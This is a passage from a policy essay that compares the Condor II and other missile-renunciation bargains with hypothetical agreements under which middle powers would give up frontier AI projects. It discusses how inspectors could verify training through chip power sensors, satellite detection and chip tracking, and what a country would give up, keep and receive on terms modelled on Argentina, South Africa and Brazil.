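By 1990 Argentina could not afford to finish the Condor II, and its foreign partners had stopped paying. Frontier AI has plenty of backers. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Lack of money is therefore unlikely to stop the leading developers soon. A negotiator would also find it hard to persuade them to stop by arguing, as the Americans did in Cape Town, that the project would never make a profit.

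That argument might work better on a middle power. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* argues that middle powers are extremely unlikely to develop frontier AI and should negotiate secure deals to import it. Oxford Martin AIGI's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) instead proposes that they pool their resources in a partnership, and cites the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* describes how Canada and European countries might build such a project. Their governments would have to fund it as they fund a warplane, without expecting to earn the money back.

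A government that thinks this way will not close its project merely because it loses money. It might close a project that was failing technically, but its promise to give up the work would then be worth less to everyone else. Argentina and Brazil both gave up missiles they had little prospect of finishing. Similarly, the AI projects that are easiest to end will tend to be the least important.

### Training and use on the same machines

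A missile has a few parts that a satellite launcher lacks, and a government can scrap them. A data centre has no equivalent parts, because developers can train models and run them on the same chips, in the same building, with much the same staff. The MTCR's clause on space programmes protects only those that could not contribute to a weapon. If an AI agreement copied that clause, a strict reading would forbid almost any large data centre.

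Inspectors would therefore have to look at what the chips were doing. Large training runs use thousands of chips for many days, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) rates the number of chips in use as a poor test, because a state that controlled the whole data centre could split a large job into smaller ones. Traffic between chips within a server may not help much either, since training and ordinary use both benefit from dividing work among chips.

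In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) had more success with a sensor clamped to a chip's power supply. The sensor first recorded the current while the chip did the work its operator had declared. A program then flagged later activity that looked different. It caught at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second samples that contained training, including training disguised in several ways, and raised one false alarm in nearly nine hours of declared work. Inspectors would not need to see the model or the customers' data.

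Kimpson tested only one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, far smaller than a frontier model. The method also depends on the operator running only the declared work while inspectors record it. If the operator also trained a model during the recording, the program could later miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. Kimpson likens this problem to warhead inspection, where inspectors must establish that a reference warhead is genuine before comparing other weapons with it. He also likens an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation but does not prove a breach.

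Even with these limits, such sensors could give AI inspectors an advantage over rocket inspectors. The sensors could distinguish training a model from ordinary use as it happens, because the two draw current differently, whereas nobody can tell from a finished motor whether its owner will use it to launch a satellite or a warhead.

AI inspectors would have much less time, however. A civilian data centre with 20,000 H100s, each doing about $10^{15}$ operations a second, would pass $10^{24}$ operations in 14 hours at full speed. At the speeds real training runs achieve, it might take a day or two. Brian Chow's lowest estimate of the warning time for a missile was several months.

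Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare ban training only above $10^{27}$ operations. The same data centre would need about 19 months at full speed to reach that limit. A higher limit gives inspectors more time but permits much more capable models, while a low one covers models far below the frontier.

Inspectors may also have to monitor the ordinary use of AI models, as anticipated in MIRI's draft treaty. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026), who also led the work on the draft treaty, expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. Scher suggests that inspectors might monitor models' output or allow chips to run only approved models. Monitoring output would be awkward in a data centre that also served hospitals and banks.

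### Data centres that nobody has declared

Checking a declared data centre is of limited use if the state also has an undeclared one. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can usually find a site with about 10,000 H100s, because its cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. The cooling equipment at a site with 1,000 H100s could be mistaken for that of a hospital or hotel, and a cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Their estimate for the larger sites rests on a single public study. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a site would be harder to find if its owner tried to hide it.

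Ownership records are also incomplete. By early 2026 researchers could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the other 4.5 million, which would leave around a million unaccounted for.

A hundred H100s would take about four months at full speed, or most of a year at realistic speeds, to reach $10^{24}$ operations, the strictest proposed limit. A government could therefore break that limit with a cluster that satellites probably could not find. Even at full speed, the same cluster would need more than 300 years to reach $10^{27}$, so it could not secretly train a model of that size. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) warns that inspectors would also struggle to find training spread over many small clusters. A government could combine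 sites this way that were each too small to notice.

Rocket programmes are harder to hide than frontier AI development because engineers have to test rockets in flight, as South Africa's did in 1989, and foreign intelligence agencies can see those flights. Developers can test an AI model indoors.

### Copies, methods and people

Once Argentina's 14 motors had left for Spain, the Air Force could no longer use them, but an AI developer can hand over a model's weights and keep a copy. The Air Force also held back guidance systems for months, but American visitors had seen one and could ask for the others. With model weights, nobody could make a reliable list of the copies to ask for.

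Solid-fuel motors also deteriorate, as the engineers at Falda del Carmen found, but a stored model does not. An old copy gradually falls behind while other developers keep training new models. If an agreement stopped frontier training everywhere, the copy would hold its value, so governments would have more reason to keep one.

In January 2025 the Biden administration created an export-control category for some AI model weights, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. A November 2026 rule removed the category, according to Morrison Foerster. The US government can still order a company to restrict access to its models, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026, but such an order cannot retrieve weights that someone has already downloaded.

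Methods are even harder to give up. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out about half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers at the frontier would eventually need more chips and become easier to detect. But methods already tested and published require no further secret research.

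The people who know these methods are easier to identify. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI. He suggests paying whistleblowers and offering their families asylum, and guesses that a legal ban would cut research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. He calls this figure speculative, and it assumes that many countries ban the work together. If only one country closed its project, its researchers could take jobs with the leading American or Chinese developers. Some of the Condor's engineers went to the United States before returning to work on Argentina's new launcher.

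AI chips are the closest match to the pits where South Africa cast its large motors, because a state that gave up its chips would need foreign suppliers to replace them. But destroying the chips would also end the civilian use the state was trying to keep, whereas South Africa could still build satellites after filling its pits with concrete.

### Access that the supplier can withdraw

A promise of access to frontier models could be as weak as the memorandum of February 1993, which did not oblige anyone to sell Argentina anything. It could even be weaker, because a provider can end API access at once, whereas a computer that has already been sold keeps working if the seller changes its mind.

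The Oxford Martin School blueprint describes the choice this creates for middle powers. If they adopt American or Chinese systems, the supplier may restrict the service or withhold its best models. If they do not, the leading countries may pull further ahead economically and militarily. The American order of June 2026 shows that the risk of relying on a foreign supplier is real.

The sponsor of a bargain can enforce it more easily if it can withdraw access. Once Argentina had joined the MTCR, Washington had fewer ways to hold it to its private promise about launchers. A supplier of AI could renew access each year as long as the other government kept its word. But that government would want protection against losing access for an unrelated reason, such as a trade dispute, and none of the missile bargains provided such protection.

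Other rewards would be harder to withdraw. GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* discusses lower prices for poorer countries, export finance and a share of the profits from AI. A government would keep any money it had already received, though the payments could stop. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* recommends that middle powers commit to buying from one another so that their suppliers have secure customers. This would reduce their dependence on the two leading countries, but it would also help build an industry that a sponsor might want them to give up.

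Open-weight models, which anyone can download, protect a country best against being cut off, but they are a poor reward for giving up frontier AI. A government that gives up nothing can download them too, and nobody has promised to keep publishing them. They may still make renunciation easier, because a country with a good free model has less need to train its own.

A country also cannot count on its good standing in another regime to spare it from chip controls. Brazil has belonged to the MTCR since 1995, but according to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced AI chips there, because of the risk that the chips will be diverted. The same requirement applies to four other countries, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

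### Who could play the American part

In the missile cases the United States applied most of the pressure, did most of the checking and supplied nearly all the rewards. It also kept its own missiles, which shows that a sponsor does not have to give up what it asks others to give up. But Argentina had no other sponsor to turn to. The Nuclear Threat Initiative cites the political scientist Scott Tollefson, who noted that the Soviet Union's collapse deprived Argentina of an important trading partner and encouraged Carlos Menem to seek closer ties with Washington. A country that gave up frontier AI today could buy models from the United States or China, and a country under pressure from one could ask the other for help.

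Washington has the means to press a middle power. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* suggests that the United States might respond to a foreign frontier project with tariffs, a block on Nvidia chips or less intelligence sharing. It would have more trouble convincing the other government that it was acting for everyone's safety, because American companies sell frontier AI and would gain a customer if the project closed. The missile negotiators faced a milder suspicion of commercial motives, since the United States also had a commercial launch industry.

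A sponsor also has to be consistent, and American chip policy has not been. In less than a year Washington permitted a large volume of chip sales to China and then tightened Chinese companies' access to chips abroad. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) reported that the tighter rule was issued just as Trump was leaving for a trip that included a meeting with Xi Jinping. Sokolski, one of the American negotiators in Cape Town, wrote in 1993 that commercial democracies are "ill-suited for the hard bargaining" that non-proliferation requires, because they like to promote trade and friendly relations. His warning applies at least as well now, because the United States trades far more in AI chips than it ever did in rocket parts.

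If the United States and China acted together, a smaller country could not play one off against the other. MIRI argues that a coalition that controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could restrain countries that stayed outside an agreement. This is plausible for a middle power because few companies make the chips. But the two governments would have to restrain their own developers first, and neither has offered to.

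*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes that middle powers form a coalition to deter anyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence. They would have some leverage, since the Netherlands is home to ASML and two of the three main memory makers are South Korean. The coalition could threaten to withhold equipment, as the MTCR's members did, but it would have little to offer in return, because without leading in AI it could not offer access to the best models.

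### One country, three sets of terms

Suppose a middle power has been training a frontier model with public money in a data centre of 20,000 H100s. It agrees with the United States to close the project, keep the data centre for civilian use and join an international AI agreement. The terms below are invented, but they follow the three missile bargains as closely as the technology allows.

| Terms | What the country gives up | What it keeps | Who checks | What it receives |
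|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentine | The project, by decree; the weights and training code, which it hands to the United States | The data centre, the staff and the right to develop AI for peaceful purposes | American officials, when the government invites them | Permission to buy American chips and models |
| South African | The project, under a signed agreement; the fast connections between servers that large training runs need | The chips, the technical records and the staff who choose to stay | American officials, while the work is under way | Support for admission, money for the conversion and better access to technology |
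| Brazilian | The project, by a public pledge, along with a new law on exports | The data centre, the staff and a large civilian training programme that is already under way | A visiting team before admission, and nobody afterwards | Support for admission and possible chip exports |

If a country gave up frontier AI on Argentina's terms, nobody could confirm that it had handed over every copy of the weights. The team losing the project would itself list what it had, as the Air Force did in 1991. The country could resume training at the data centre the day after the inspectors left, and they could not return without an invitation. If the promise not to train had no stated end, a later government could argue that the promise had expired, as Argentina's did about its launcher. Sensors like Kimpson's would help monitor the declared data centre, but only if the government let inspectors install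 them and supervise the first recordings.

The South African terms would do more to delay a restart. Without fast connections, the 20,000 chips could run many models but could not easily train a very large one. The country would also build up a record of following the rules before it joined, as South Africa did by applying the MTCR's controls "as if South Africa was a member", according to SA Communication Service. But engineers could reconnect the servers indoors, and much faster than South Africa could have rebuilt its motor plant. The terms would not cover small experiments, training in rented data centres abroad or research by the models the country was still allowed to run. New methods of training over slow connections would weaken the terms further.

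Terms like Brazil's would leave the most unchecked. The civilian programme might train models for medicine or the national language, using the same chips and much of the same code as the frontier project. Without a verified limit on the size of the programme's training runs, the government could resume the frontier project under another name. If its pledge covered only exports, it could also keep buying smuggled chips. A Brazilian official made a similar argument when he said his country's 1994 pledge did not cover purchases for its launcher.

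The better the country's project was doing, the more likely it would be to hold out for the Brazilian terms, and it could cite Brazil as a precedent. The United States would have reason to insist on the South African terms, but those terms would make the data centre less useful, because the largest models need fast connections even for ordinary use. The two sides could avoid that loss by leaving the connections in place and keeping inspectors or sensors in the data centre permanently. None of the three missile bargains included permanent inspection, so the negotiators would have to look for a precedent elsewhere, most likely in nuclear safeguards.
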